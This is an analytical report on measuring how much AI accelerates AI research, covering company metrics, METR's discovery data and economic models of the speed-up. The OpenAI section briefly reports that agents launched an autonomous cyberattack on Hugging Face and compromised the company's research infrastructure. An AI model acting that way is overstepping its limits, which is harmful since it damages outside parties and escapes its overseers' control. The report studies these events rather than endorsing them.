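In *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D* (2024), six participants predicted that systems able to solve a proposed set of evaluations could automate a significant part of AI research. Some descriptions of their jobs suggested that such systems might take over half of their working hours. Two others were more sceptical because research relies on harder and more open-ended tasks. Five participants recommended measuring how much AI tools help researchers instead of testing agents alone.

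### Judging what to do next

Anthropic tested the judgment of its models on real research sessions from January to March 2026, in which researchers had worked with Claude on problems such as a training run that kept crashing. Anthropic picked 129 moments at which the researcher took an unhelpful direction, showed various Claude models only the work up to that point, and asked what they would do next. Another Claude model, which could see how the session turned out, judged whether the tested model or the researcher had the better idea.

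Claude Opus 4.5, the company's best model in November 2025, beat the researcher's choice 51% of the time. Mythos Preview did so 64% of the time in April 2026. With 129 moments, each figure has a margin of error of about eight or nine points, so the evidence of improvement is reasonable but not overwhelming.

Anthropic deliberately chose moments when the researchers had made a poor choice, so the 64% does not mean that the model has better judgment than they do. When Anthropic ran the test on 127 moments when the researcher's next step was already strong, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time.

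Together, the two figures give a rough idea of how the model would do across a whole session. If a fraction f of the researcher's choices are poor and the rest are strong, the model has the better idea in a share of cases equal to

0.64f + 0.20(1 − f)

If 20% of the researcher's choices are poor, the share is about 29%. It reaches 50% only if about 68% of them are poor. This is only an illustration, because real sessions also contain many middling choices, but it suggests that letting the model make every decision would have been a mistake in April 2026. The model could still help as an adviser if the researcher could tell when to listen to it, but that takes time and judgment, as checking an agent's code does.

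Anthropic's test covers small decisions within a project. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested something closer to choosing the project itself. Models had to pick the better of two AI safety proposals. On 92 pairs, the best model agreed with experts' labels 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for humans. Guessing would give 50%. Sarah Wang reran the test in November with newer models (*GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE*, 2026). Two scored near chance and one below it.

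The test is small enough that, with one answer per pair, guessing would score between about 40% and 60% in 19 runs out of 20. Even the best model's 60% is therefore only weak evidence of skill, and a score a little below 50% doesn't show that a newer model is worse. The lack of improvement is more informative, because the newer models did much better than their predecessors on most other benchmarks.

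The experts' labels may also be wrong. Humans match them only 77% of the time, so people who know the field disagree quite often about which proposal is better. Chan and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Wen and colleagues (2025) in which AI systems predicted which of two research ideas would do better on benchmarks. The right answer came from running both ideas, and the AI systems sometimes outperformed human experts. Models may be better at predicting measurable results than at agreeing with experts about what is worth doing, and it is not obvious which ability makes a better researcher. A person choosing a project needs both, since an idea can raise a benchmark score without being important.

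### Eight times the code at Anthropic

According to Anthropic's records, the amount of code merged per engineer per day stayed constant from 2021 to 2024, started climbing in 2025 and reached 8 times the 2024 level in the second quarter of 2026. By May of that year, Claude was writing more than 80% of the merged code. The rest was at most about 1.6 times the 2024 level, and some of it was automatically generated, so nearly all of the growth came from Claude.

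Anthropic thinks the factor of 8 almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. It does not reward staff for writing more lines of code, so they have one less reason to inflate the count. But in the GitHub records described earlier, lines of code grew far more than commits or releases.

In a March 2026 poll of 130 people from Anthropic's research teams, the median respondent estimated that they produced about 4 times as much with Mythos Preview as they would have without any AI. The question was about the kinds of projects they would have been working on anyway, which should exclude most of the work that people do only because AI has made it easy. The estimate is therefore closer to uplift on old tasks than on new ones.

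Anthropic expects the true figure to be somewhat lower and cites METR's evidence that developers overestimate the benefit of AI. If the respondents overestimated by a factor of about 1.5, as developers did in the 2025 trial, the median would be about 2.7, which is still a large gain in output. Estimating the resulting gain in research speed requires further assumptions about how well code, computing power and judgment can substitute for one another.

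Some of the extra output is work that would not have happened without AI. In April 2026, Claude made over 800 fixes that cut one class of errors in Anthropic's API by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do the same work. The fixes were presumably worth less than what an engineer could otherwise have done in four years, but they may have been worth far more than the few days of supervision they required.

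Anthropic also measures how often Claude Code sessions succeed. On the most open-ended tasks, the success rate reached 76% in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. In one such session, Claude investigated why a routine upgrade had begun crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. It tested one setting at a time until it found the obscure debugging option responsible, then confirmed a fix. This took about two hours, compared with the two or three days such work would normally take. Claude ran and analyzed these experiments with little from the engineer beyond some text and access to the computers.

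The success rate is less reliable than the example. A Claude model decides whether each session succeeded, and the AI judge in METR's transcript study was often too generous. The mix of tasks people give Claude also changes from month to month. A 50-point rise is too large to dismiss for these reasons, but the true success rate could be far from 76%.

Faster coding at Anthropic has created backlogs in code review and in deciding which ideas to pursue, both outside the phases of work where AI has helped most. Code review has become a bottleneck as more code moves around the company. Anthropic now has Claude check every proposed change, and the company calculated that this check would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its Claude website. Staff are also producing more initiatives, tools and simulations than the company can pursue, so choosing between them matters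 more.

### Agent-hours at OpenAI

OpenAI reported that its research organization used 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday in mid-August 2026. Before June, its agents had run for less total time than its people worked. By its own measurements, the company had also met its goal of building an "automated research intern", a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

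An agent-workday is eight hours of an agent running. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* explains that 3.1 agent-workdays amount to 24.8 agent-hours for each eight-hour human day, counting parallel agents and any subagents they start. If a researcher sets four agents on the same bug for two hours and uses only one of the answers, that still adds a full agent-workday. Slower agents would add more because they would run for longer on the same task.

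The figure therefore measures labor input rather than research output. Epoch AI's study of Codex engineers came closer to measuring output because it estimated how long their merged code would have taken to write by hand.

An average also doesn't show how unevenly people use the agents. The median researcher used more than $600 of computing a day, at the prices OpenAI charges customers, while a researcher at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000, nearly twelve times as much. Heavy users probably account for a large share of the agent-hours. OpenAI counts everyone in its research organization as a researcher, including managers and people who build infrastructure, so some of the difference comes from people having different jobs.

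OpenAI sorted the text its agents produced by phase of research. In January, most of it was code for research and infrastructure. By August every category had grown, notably technical help and monitoring training runs. High-level planning remained a minimal share, as one would expect if people still make the decisions, which OpenAI confirms they do. However, the amount of text is a poor measure of influence over decisions, because an agent might write 50,000 words of code and logs in an afternoon and then a single sentence recommending that the team drop the project.

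The growth in technical help from agents has visibly changed how people work. Several OpenAI teams held office hours to help researchers fix their experiments. Attendance fell in 2026, and one team stopped holding them. Posts also fell in one of the main internal channels where researchers ask other teams for support, and OpenAI does not believe that the questions moved to another channel run by people. These are changes in behaviour rather than survey answers, and they suggest that the agents are saving time for both the researchers and the colleagues who would have replied.

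The agents still needed a lot of help with longer tasks. Over the six months to July, people intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. Success rates generally rose over the same period, but a success in this data often includes a human correction. Interventions were this common even though Claude Opus 4.6 had a 12-hour time horizon by February, perhaps because METR's tasks are tidier than most research. Researchers may also intervene because they have changed their minds about what they want.

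OpenAI's success rates exclude tasks whose outcome was uncertain. This is hard to avoid, but it probably leaves out much of the work most typical of research, in which nobody knows for some time whether an experiment has taught them anything.

OpenAI researchers are also running more experiments. The number per active experimenter reached its highest level in August 2026, in records going back to January 2025. Their use of Codex grew over the same period, but so did the computing power available to them, which increased significantly. More computing power would let researchers run more experiments even with the same tools, so the increase alone is weak evidence of how much AI contributed. OpenAI expects computing power to become a more important limit as other bottlenecks ease. It also warns that overall progress probably will not keep pace with its measures of activity.

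Agents can slow research too. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI paused some training after agents launched an autonomous cyberattack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On July 20, OpenAI discovered that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It temporarily shut down the service that its training runs depended on, then paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release.

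A second restriction followed on August 7, after early evidence that the company's Astra model might have dangerous cyber capabilities. In the next week, the computing power assigned to reinforcement learning on models of that class fell by 59.2%. Researchers offset about 85% of the fall by moving computing power to other models, so OpenAI's total use would have looked almost normal from the outside. Measures of total activity, including agent-hours, can therefore miss this kind of delay in work on a company's most advanced model.

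### Google's two accounts

Google DeepMind reached a more modest conclusion. *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), its safety and security report for the model of that name, found "no significant end-to-end acceleration" of AI research. It also found that AI is automating some components of the work while humans remain involved.

The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) cites a report that AI wrote over 75% of the lab's production code. According to the report, the share of code changes with roughly 75% AI involvement rose from about 44% in April to 91% in September, but about 88% of changes needed repeated guidance or contributions from a person.

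The share of Google's code changes that were heavily AI-assisted rose from less than half to nearly all in five months, but the company detected no significant acceleration from start to finish. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) adds that Google's internal index of model capabilities had risen at a steady rate. Gemini 4 Argon scored above the trend, but Google attributed this to more computing power and organizational investment.

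AI could have contributed even though the trend stayed steady. New improvements may be getting harder to find, in which case progress would have slowed without AI. The index also responds late. METR (2026) points out that an acceleration in capabilities becomes visible only in finished models, and that estimating AI's part in it requires separating out the contributions of human researchers and computing power. Much of the research behind a model released in October was done in the spring and summer, when AI was doing less of the work. Google's finding is therefore good evidence against a large speed-up in the first half of 2026, but weaker evidence about the autumn.

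Seven weeks later, in an interview published on November 29, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, instead described recursive self-improvement as a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities. Google had released four Gemini 4 models between October 13 and November 18.

The two accounts may be compatible. Kavukcuoglu uses "recursive self-improvement" to mean AI systems helping scientists to design, train and debug their successors. That is a much weaker claim than AI building its successors unaided, and the safety report also describes AI doing part of the work. AI could also have become more useful between September and November. But "a major factor" is hard to reconcile with "no significant end-to-end acceleration" unless the situation had changed quickly, and the interview included no measurement showing that it had. More frequent releases don't show it either, because a company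 can release models more often without improving them faster, and Google was also spending heavily on infrastructure that year. The safety report is the better evidence until Google publishes a newer assessment.

### What the companies gain from their figures

All three companies sell coding agents, so they benefit when customers believe that agents make skilled staff more productive. OpenAI has reused its figure of 3.1 agent-workdays in an essay for businesses about work that AI now makes affordable. Reports of AI achievements also tend to favour successes, as METR notes, so it is hard to generalize from them. In its account of the 800 fixes, for example, Anthropic does not say how many similar projects failed.

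A company can also have reasons to report less acceleration. Google's safety policy sets critical capability levels, thresholds at which Google considers stronger safeguards. Two of them concern AI research, one for automating it and one for accelerating it. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, quotes Gemini 4 Argon's model card as listing both as not reached. Finding significant acceleration would have made that conclusion harder to defend.

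Anthropic has incentives both to emphasize the acceleration of AI research and to play down its risks. *When AI builds itself* argues that governments and companies should have the option of slowing AI development, and evidence of rapid acceleration supports that case. In a February 2026 risk report, the company argued that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. A large speed-up and a low risk could both be real, but METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which drew on non-public material from Anthropic, found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion and had significant problems with analytical rigor. The review shows that outside checks can find faults in a company's reasoning even when the underlying data are not public.

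The figures may be accurate despite the companies' incentives, and the companies have published some results that weaken their own claims. Anthropic reported that its models' next steps beat a strong human choice only about 20% of the time, and OpenAI reported how often people had to intervene. These disclosures deserve more trust than the headline numbers because neither company had an obvious commercial reason to make them.

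Chan and colleagues propose better measures. Companies could track how researchers divide their time, how they distribute computing power, and what share of research spending goes on capital instead of staff. They could also run trials that compare people with AI systems. If AI were replacing researchers' labor, spending should shift from salaries to computing, and people's time should shift away from the phases of research that AI had taken over. No single measure is enough, because a rising share of spending on computing, for instance, could mean only that a company had bought more processors for larger training runs. Where such figures are commercially sensitive, Chan and colleagues suggest that companies share them only with auditors or government officials.

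### The public record of discoveries

Researchers can avoid relying on the companies by checking whether publicly known discoveries have become more frequent. METR collected historical data on three kinds of discovery, mostly up to early August 2026, and looked for a change around the start of that year. AI agents gathered and analyzed the data, and METR warns that some mistakes probably remain.

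Discovery of security flaws has accelerated sharply. The curl project had 9 reported vulnerabilities in 2025 and 36 by late June 2026. OpenSSL, which encrypts much of the internet's traffic, had 6 in 2025 and 39 by early August 2026, and AI found at least 18 of those 39. Serious flaws increased less than minor ones, and the number of flaws that attackers are known to have exploited grew much more slowly than the number discovered. AI has therefore raised the number of flaws found more than the number that are serious or known to be exploited, which are better measures of practical importance.

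METR found that AI has probably accelerated research in mathematics, but that the effect is hard to measure. Monthly submissions of combinatorics papers to the main preprint server roughly doubled between January and July, from 377 to 743, though not every paper contains a discovery. In 2026, AI helped solve three problems from long-standing lists of open questions. The case for acceleration became much stronger in November, when Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026).

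METR found no clear acceleration in optimization, the category closest to AI research. It examined seven long-running efforts, including the two speedruns, a chess engine, data compression and software for scheduling and planning problems. The chess engine, Stockfish, has gained about 50 Elo points a year since 2013, with no sign of speeding up. Progress in the nanoGPT speedrun did pick up from September 2025, and METR thinks some entrants may have used AI without saying so.

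METR finds this puzzling, because AI systems have set records on individual optimization problems at little cost. Part of the explanation may be that people have spent much more on searching for security flaws. Optimization may also be harder for language models, or the easy gains may already be gone in projects where experts have competed for years. All seven efforts have a numerical score, so good measurement is not enough to produce an acceleration. This is evidence against the view that AI will speed up research wherever a machine can check the result.

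The companies could also be making discoveries that they don't publish. Improvements in training efficiency are among their most valuable secrets, and Anthropic limits how much the public version of Claude Fable 5 will help with developing frontier language models. An outside researcher competing in a speedrun may therefore get less help from the model than an Anthropic employee would.

The improvements that companies have disclosed vary in size. In May 2025, Google DeepMind announced that its AlphaEvolve system had sped up an important part of Gemini's software by 23%, which cut the model's training time by 1%. This implies that the part accounted for only about 5% of training time, so even an infinitely fast version would have saved little more than 5%. OpenAI reported a larger gain from GPT-5.6 Sol, which itself launched and monitored the training of a speculator, a small model that predicts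 a large model's next words so that the large model can check several at once. The resulting improvements made text generation more than 15% more efficient in a production system. Progress is easy to measure in this phase of research.

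## Models that convert coding speed into research speed

Simple economic models can turn two of Anthropic's figures into estimates of how much faster the company's research goes. The figures are the 8-fold increase in merged code and its researchers' estimate of 4 times as much output.

### When the mix of tasks stays fixed

Amdahl's law, a rule from computing, gives the gain when only part of a process gets faster. If coding takes up a fraction p of a job and becomes s times as fast, the whole job becomes faster by a factor of

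1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Suppose coding takes up half of an eight-hour job and becomes 8 times as fast. The coding now takes half an hour and the rest still takes four hours, so the whole job takes 4.5 hours and is 1.78 times as fast. Even if coding took no time, the other four hours would remain, so the job could never be more than twice as fast.

Coding falls from half of working time to 11% in this example, and slower work takes up the rest. OpenAI similarly expects the least automatable tasks to take up more of its researchers' effort. Anthropic argues that the gains could still be large, because setting the direction of research is only a single-digit percentage of the work. If that share were 5%, and people did it at their old speed while AI did the rest instantly, research would be 20 times faster. The limit is 2 times if AI speeds up only coding and coding is half the work.

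The law assumes that people keep doing tasks in the same proportions. A researcher who works a full day at the new speed would then produce 1.78 times as much code and 1.78 times as much of everything else. Under this assumption, code output could at most double, however fast coding became. An 8-fold increase therefore means that people at Anthropic have changed what they do, or that the extra code isn't comparable with the old.

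### When researchers change the mix

In July 2026, Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, estimated the serial labor acceleration that the 8-fold increase implies if the new code is comparable. Serial labor acceleration is how many times faster all staff would have to work without AI to match the benefit of the AI they have. An acceleration of 3 means that a company's AI tools help it as much as having everyone think, write, code and hold meetings three times as fast without AI.

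Kwa's simplest model uses the Cobb-Douglas form, a standard way for economists to combine two inputs:

Y = C^β × N^(1 − β)

Here Y is research output, C is the amount of code and N is the amount of other work, all as multiples of their levels before AI. The exponent β is the share of time that researchers spent coding before AI, which Kwa sets at one half. He assumes that AI doesn't help with other work. If C is 8 and N is 1, Y is 8^0.5, or 2.83.

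The Cobb-Douglas gain exceeds Amdahl's 1.78 because researchers respond to faster coding by using more code. They still spend half the day coding, so in eight hours they produce what used to be 32 hours' worth of code and four hours' worth of other work. Keeping the old proportions would have given them about seven hours' worth of each. The inequality from Cunningham and Whitfill also applies here, so the gain in value lies between the uplift on the old mix of tasks, which is 1.78, and the uplift on the new mix, which is 36/8, or 4.5.

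### How easily code makes up for other work

The Cobb-Douglas form builds in one assumption about how well extra code makes up for a shortage of other work. The constant elasticity of substitution (CES) form allows that to vary:

Y = [βC^ρ + (1 − β)N^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input can replace the other. At σ = 0, researchers need code and other work in fixed proportions, which gives Amdahl's result. At σ = 1, the formula becomes Cobb-Douglas. At higher values, the two inputs are closer substitutes.

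For each value of σ, Kwa calculated how much faster coding must have become for researchers to produce 8 times as much code, assuming they divide their time in the way that most helps research.

| Elasticity σ | Speed-up in coding per hour | Share of time now spent coding | Serial labor acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 114 | 3.5% | 2.56 |
| 0.5 | 23.3 | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8 | 50% | 2.83 |
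| 2 | 4.8 | 83% | 2.91 |
| 3 | 4.2 | 95% | 3.07 |

The answer hardly changes between 0.5 and 2 because two effects nearly cancel. At 0.5, extra code is worth little without more of the other work, so researchers spend much less time coding. To write 8 times as much code in a third of the time, they must code about 23 times as fast, and the hours they save let them do two thirds more of everything else. At 2, extra code is worth more, so researchers spend most of their time coding. They need to code only 4.8 times as fast to write 8 times as much, but their other work falls to a third of its old level.

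The near-perfect cancellation is partly luck, since it works best when output has grown by a factor of e², or about 7.4, which is close to 8. It also depends on knowing how much code people produced instead of how fast they coded. If we knew only that coding had become 8 times as fast per hour, the same formula would give an acceleration of 2.2 at σ = 0.5 and 4.5 at σ = 2. Kwa therefore considers code output the better starting point.

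Kwa also uses the table to argue that σ is at least about 0.5, since he doubts that Anthropic's researchers write code more than 23 times as fast as before or spend less than 17% of their time coding. But this argument holds only if researchers write only code that is worth their time. Someone confident that research needs code and judgment in nearly fixed proportions could conclude from the same 8-fold increase that people are writing too much code.

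The share of time spent coding affects the result far more than σ does. Kwa chose one half because it was roughly the median of what people he asked found reasonable, and he acknowledges substantial uncertainty. A share of one third gives a Cobb-Douglas estimate of exactly 2, and the 11% that Microsoft developers reported for coding alone gives 1.26. AI researchers may well spend more of their time coding than those developers do.

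### Whether the extra code is worth as much

AI may write more lines than a person would for the same function. Kwa found that ten developers in METR's 2025 trial who had completed tasks both with and without AI produced code about 1.83 times as long with AI (interval 1.22 to 2.57). Dividing the eightfold increase in code by 1.83 leaves a 4.4-fold increase, which lowers the Cobb-Douglas estimate to 2.09.

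Kwa doubts that wordiness explains much more than a factor of two. Output per person at Anthropic was already 2.5 times the old level in late 2025, when AI wrote most of the code. Over the next two quarters it rose to 5.8 and then 8 times the old level, and he has heard that the newer models aren't much wordier. This is a good argument against blaming wordiness for the recent growth. But he adds that code could become more bloated once researchers no longer have time to read it.

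Some of the new code may have little value. METR staff have used AI to diagram the dependencies between a project's tasks, and to redo a project's entire statistical method for a single check. The CES form already assumes that each extra piece of code is worth less than the last, so Kwa would reduce his estimate further only if people write more low-value code than the formula predicts. He also suggests a minimum value for such code. By the same reasoning as in the dashboard example, if AI makes a task 25 times as fast, each hour the task would have taken by hand must be worth at least 1/25 of an hour of ordinary coding.

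That argument fails if researchers code because they enjoy it, as some participants in the 2025 trial did. Suppose coding becomes 5 times as fast and a researcher goes from coding for half the day to coding for 80% of it. Their output of code rises 8-fold (5 × 0.8/0.5), but their other work falls to 40% of its former level. In the Cobb-Douglas model, their research output rises by a factor of √(8 × 0.4), or 1.79. If they had kept coding for half the day, it would have risen by a factor of √5, or 2.24. Someone who saw only the 8-fold increase in code and assumed the researcher divided their time sensibly would have estimated a factor of √8, or 2.83.

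AI probably also speeds up routine code more than critical code, such as the code for a large training run. Kwa modelled this by setting the speed-up for critical code to the cube root of the speed-up for routine code, so if routine code becomes 27 times as fast, critical code becomes 3 times as fast. He assumed the two kinds of code are poor substitutes for each other. If each took up half of coding time before AI, the acceleration is 2.49. Varying routine code's share from 30% to 90% gives accelerations between 2.33 and 2.66, and also correcting for wordiness lowers that range to 1.84–2.08.

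Anthropic's figure also depends on who counts as a contributor. It is an average over everyone who has merged code in the past year, so it could rise because occasional contributors stopped coding. Some of the growth could also come from people who work on products rather than research. Kwa considers a large distortion unlikely.

After considering these problems, Kwa settles on a central estimate of about 2.5 for the acceleration from coding agents alone. If AI also made everything besides coding 1.3 times as fast, his uncorrected estimate would rise from 2.83 to 3.22.

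Others at METR disagree. Nate Rush, a co-author of the 2025 trial, finds a doubling plausible for a single researcher but thinks Kwa infers too much from one number. Rush suggests the code might be 1.5 times as wordy, and about half of what remains after adjusting for that might have very little value, which would leave around 2.5 times as much useful code. The table applies the Cobb-Douglas formula to each estimate of the increase in code and to different shares of time spent coding.

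| Share of time spent coding before AI | 8 times the code | 4.4 times, after correcting for wordiness | 2.5 times, as Rush suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.52 | 1.34 | 1.20 |
| 33% | 2.00 | 1.64 | 1.36 |
| 50% | 2.83 | 2.09 | 1.58 |
| 70% | 4.29 | 2.81 | 1.90 |

Rush's objection is strong because each correction is modest and together they bring the estimate well below 2. The 8-fold increase is good evidence of some acceleration, but we can't tell from it whether the figure is 1.5 or 2.8 without more information about the code.

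### Adding computing power

Faster researchers still have to wait for experiments, and those need processors. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at that AI safety organisation, proposes a rough rule for increases of up to about 30 times:

research progress = (serial labor acceleration)^0.55 × (computing power for experiments)^0.45

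The exponents add up to one, so doubling both staff speed and computing power would double the rate of progress. The rule doesn't account for how discoveries tend to get harder to find.

If staff become 4 times as fast and computing power stays the same, research goes about 2.15 times as fast. Greenblatt attributes about a third of AI progress to larger training runs, which faster researchers don't directly enlarge, and the rest to better algorithms. Overall progress is therefore 2/3 × 2.15 + 1/3, or about 1.75, times as fast.

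Greenblatt is unsure of the exponents and considers 0.3 and 0.7 both somewhat plausible for labor. With the same fourfold acceleration, research would go 1.5 times as fast at 0.3 and 2.6 times as fast at 0.7. The acceleration needed to double overall AI progress varies even more, from 3.7 times at 0.7 to 5.3 times at 0.55 and 21 times at 0.3.

Anthropic states in its system card for Mythos Preview (the safety report published with the model) that doubling overall progress would need about ten times the uplift it had observed. If "uplift" means the fourfold figure from its poll, the required uplift would be 40-fold. Greenblatt thinks this is far too high. Under his rule, it would require a labor exponent of about 0.25, lower than any he considers. Anthropic may be using a different model or definition of uplift, and he asks it to publish whichever it uses.

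The form of the rule is as uncertain as its exponents. It is a Cobb-Douglas formula, so it assumes that the elasticity of substitution between labor and computing power is 1. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) estimates that elasticity using data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. The estimate is based on how much more computing power per employee the companies bought as it became cheaper relative to wages. If wages rise by 10% relative to the price of computing power and companies respond by using 26% more of it per employee, the elasticity is about 2.6.

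Their main estimate of the elasticity of substitution between researchers and computing power was 2.58, which means that researchers can largely make up for a shortage of processors. When they allowed for the growing size of the leading models, since a useful experiment may have to grow with them, the estimate fell to −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in their model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that researchers can't make up for a shortage of experiments at all.

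With fixed computing power and Greenblatt's weights, a fourfold labor acceleration would make research about 2.5 times as fast at an elasticity of 2.58, 1.7 times as fast at 0.5 and no faster at zero. Whitfill and Wu had only 27 yearly observations and assumed that every company always used a third as much computing power for research as for training, so their results can't settle which elasticity is right. Greenblatt's elasticity of 1 is a reasonable middle value, but little direct evidence supports it.

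Kwa estimates that computing power is also growing, roughly tripling each year. Under Greenblatt's rule, this multiplies research input by 3^0.45, or about 1.6, even if AI doesn't speed up researchers. A company can therefore make faster progress while AI's own contribution remains fairly small.

### Lower estimates of the acceleration

Greenblatt guesses, with low confidence, that the serial labor acceleration at Anthropic was about 1.55 in April 2026, or 1.75 for research engineering alone. He does not believe that staff were working 4 times as fast, and he thinks Anthropic employees who have considered the question in detail would also give an answer closer to 1.5 than to 4.

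He mainly objects that Anthropic did not explain what it meant by productivity in the poll, what question it asked or how long people spent answering. Anthropic later published more about the poll's method. A fourfold serial acceleration is a much stronger claim than it may seem. If he believed it, he would cut his median forecast for AI that can automate coding from four years away to 1.3 years away.

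"4 times as productive" could mean several things. Parallel labor acceleration is the increase in the number of staff that would be worth as much as the AI. This is closest to what METR (2026) asked about when it had technical workers imagine hiring copies of themselves. A parallel acceleration is worth less than a serial acceleration of the same size because more people take more work to coordinate. The phrase could also mean the uplift on new tasks, which is how much longer this week's work would have taken without AI.

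Confusion between these meanings could explain much of the disagreement. In *My picture of the present in AI* (2026), written just before the Mythos announcement, Greenblatt guessed that engineers' current work might take 3 to 20 times as long without AI, but that AI had made engineering at OpenAI and Anthropic only about 1.6 times as fast in serial terms. He thought sloppier and less well understood code also reduced the benefit. He estimated that overall AI progress was only 1.15 to 1.2 times as fast as it would have been without AI, because it also depends on other research labor and on inputs besides labor.

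The table applies Greenblatt's rule to three estimates of the acceleration, with computing power held fixed and larger training runs still providing a third of AI progress.

| Serial labor acceleration | Overall progress, labor exponent 0.3 | Exponent 0.55 | Exponent 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.55 (Greenblatt) | 1.09 | 1.18 | 1.24 |
| 2.5 (Kwa) | 1.21 | 1.44 | 1.60 |
| 4 (Anthropic's poll, taken literally) | 1.34 | 1.76 | 2.09 |

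AI improved in the few months between Greenblatt's estimate and Kwa's. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, cites a later private estimate by Greenblatt of a 1.7 times speed-up for research labor. One of its forecasters, Daniel Kokotajlo, put the speed-up for coding alone at 2 times and expected the gain above 1 to double every five months. At that pace, the coding speed-up would reach 20 times, the figure he estimated for full automation, in about 21 months.

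If coding is half the job and nothing else improves, the Cobb-Douglas model converts a 20-fold coding speed-up into a serial acceleration of about 4.5, which Greenblatt's rule converts into overall progress 1.85 times as fast. In practice, AI that could automate all coding would probably help with much of the other work too.

### Whether the gains could sustain themselves

A one-off speed-up is different from an acceleration that sustains itself, in which better AI speeds up research enough to produce still faster improvements without more people or processors. In the model in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), the acceleration sustains itself only if each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many AI benchmarks into one score, raises research productivity by at least 15%. The paper's rough estimate of the increase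 since the launch of coding agents is 9% per point, although it seems to be rising.

The 9% is based on the uplift engineers reported, so if they overstated it, the true figure is lower. The calculation therefore suggests that AI was not yet driving a self-sustaining acceleration in September 2026, but it does not show how far away one was.

Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, finds the question closer to balanced. In his model, AI must both take over new research tasks quickly enough and get more work out of each processor on the tasks it can already do. Taking over tasks alone isn't enough, because a fixed stock of processors would have to spread across more of them. Both conditions held in 49% of his simulations, but he warns against reading that share as a probability.

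Tadepalli assumes that research tasks are complements, with an elasticity of 0.61 and a plausible range from 0 to 0.83. Kwa's argument would exclude values below 0.5 if code and other work substitute for each other about as easily as research tasks in general do. But knowing the elasticity exactly would remove only about 2% of the uncertainty over whether both conditions hold, while knowing how quickly AI is becoming more efficient would remove 45%. Published estimates of that rate differ tenfold.

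### The data that would narrow the range

The most important unknown about AI companies' current speed-up is how much useful research the extra code represents. With Greenblatt's preferred exponents, the gain in overall progress is 18% using his estimate of the acceleration and 76% using the poll's. The labor exponent matters almost as much, but it is harder to measure because companies have usually expanded staff and computing power together.

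Anthropic could use its own records to compare samples of code merged in 2024 and 2026, after removing every line that the programs don't need. It could also ask engineers which of the 2026 changes they would have made by hand, and count research code separately from product code.

Records of how researchers spend their time would show what share went to coding before AI, and today's share would test Kwa's assumptions about σ. Anthropic already has some of this information. Tadepalli notes that the company has sorted its model research into 378 kinds of task, weighted them by staff time and rated how far AI has automated each, but has published only totals. Cunningham and colleagues also ask companies to disclose how they divide research spending among staff, data, experiments and running AI models, which would help estimate the exponents for labor and computing power.

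## The arguments for each comparison

Better data would narrow these estimates, but it might not end the argument, because people start with different ideas of what AI research is like. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports on an expert workshop on automating AI research, held in July 2025 by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University. Participants with strong views fell into two groups. One group expected AI to take over more and more of the work and end up far more capable than people at everything. The other expected slower progress that would level off while people were still better at some important tasks. The paper cites *AI 2027*, a scenario by Kokotajlo and others, as a published example of the first view, and *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by the Princeton researchers Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor,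 as an example of the second.

Both groups could explain evidence against their view. Models in 2025 were bad at operating a mouse and keyboard, which a sceptic could take as a sign of limited general intelligence. An optimist could blame the software connecting the models to the computer, and expect the models to catch up once it improved. When optimists pointed to the growing share of research tasks that AI could do, sceptics could answer that those tasks were unusually easy to describe and score. On that view, AI has so far automated the parts of research that most resemble a contest, and rapid progress only means that it will reach the hard parts sooner.

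### Research as a contest

The fullest case for the contest comparison comes from Anthropic and one of its founders, Jack Clark, who co-wrote the company's *When AI builds itself*. In *Automating AI Research*, Clark (2026) argues that AI research is mostly like building with Lego, rather than like discovering general relativity. Researchers take a system that works, enlarge some part of it, fix what breaks and repeat. Ideas that change the field, such as the transformer (the design behind today's language models), are rare, and Clark doubts that AI can produce them yet. But he thinks AI may not need them to automate its own development. In May 2026, he estimated a more than 60% chance that, by the end of 2028, an AI system could build its own successor without human involvement.

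Much of this work does have a numerical score. A program can time a piece of code, measure how well a model predicts text, or check whether an agent has reproduced a published result. Clark cites large gains on such tests. On CORE-Bench, which asks agents to reproduce papers' results from their code, the best score rose from about 21.5% on the hardest tasks in September 2024 to 95.5% in December 2025. On MLE-Bench, made from 75 data-science competitions, the best score rose from 16.9% to 64.4% in sixteen months.

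However, agents have not always matched human researchers on tasks with a clear score. PostTrainBench asks an agent to train a small raw model further to do well on set benchmarks. By April 2026 the best agents scored 25% to 28%, while human researchers' trained versions of the same models scored 51%.

Agents can also run the trials themselves. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who doubts that AI progress will take off, accepts this in Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement*. He expects agents to be useful for tasks such as lowering a model's test loss (its prediction error on unseen text).

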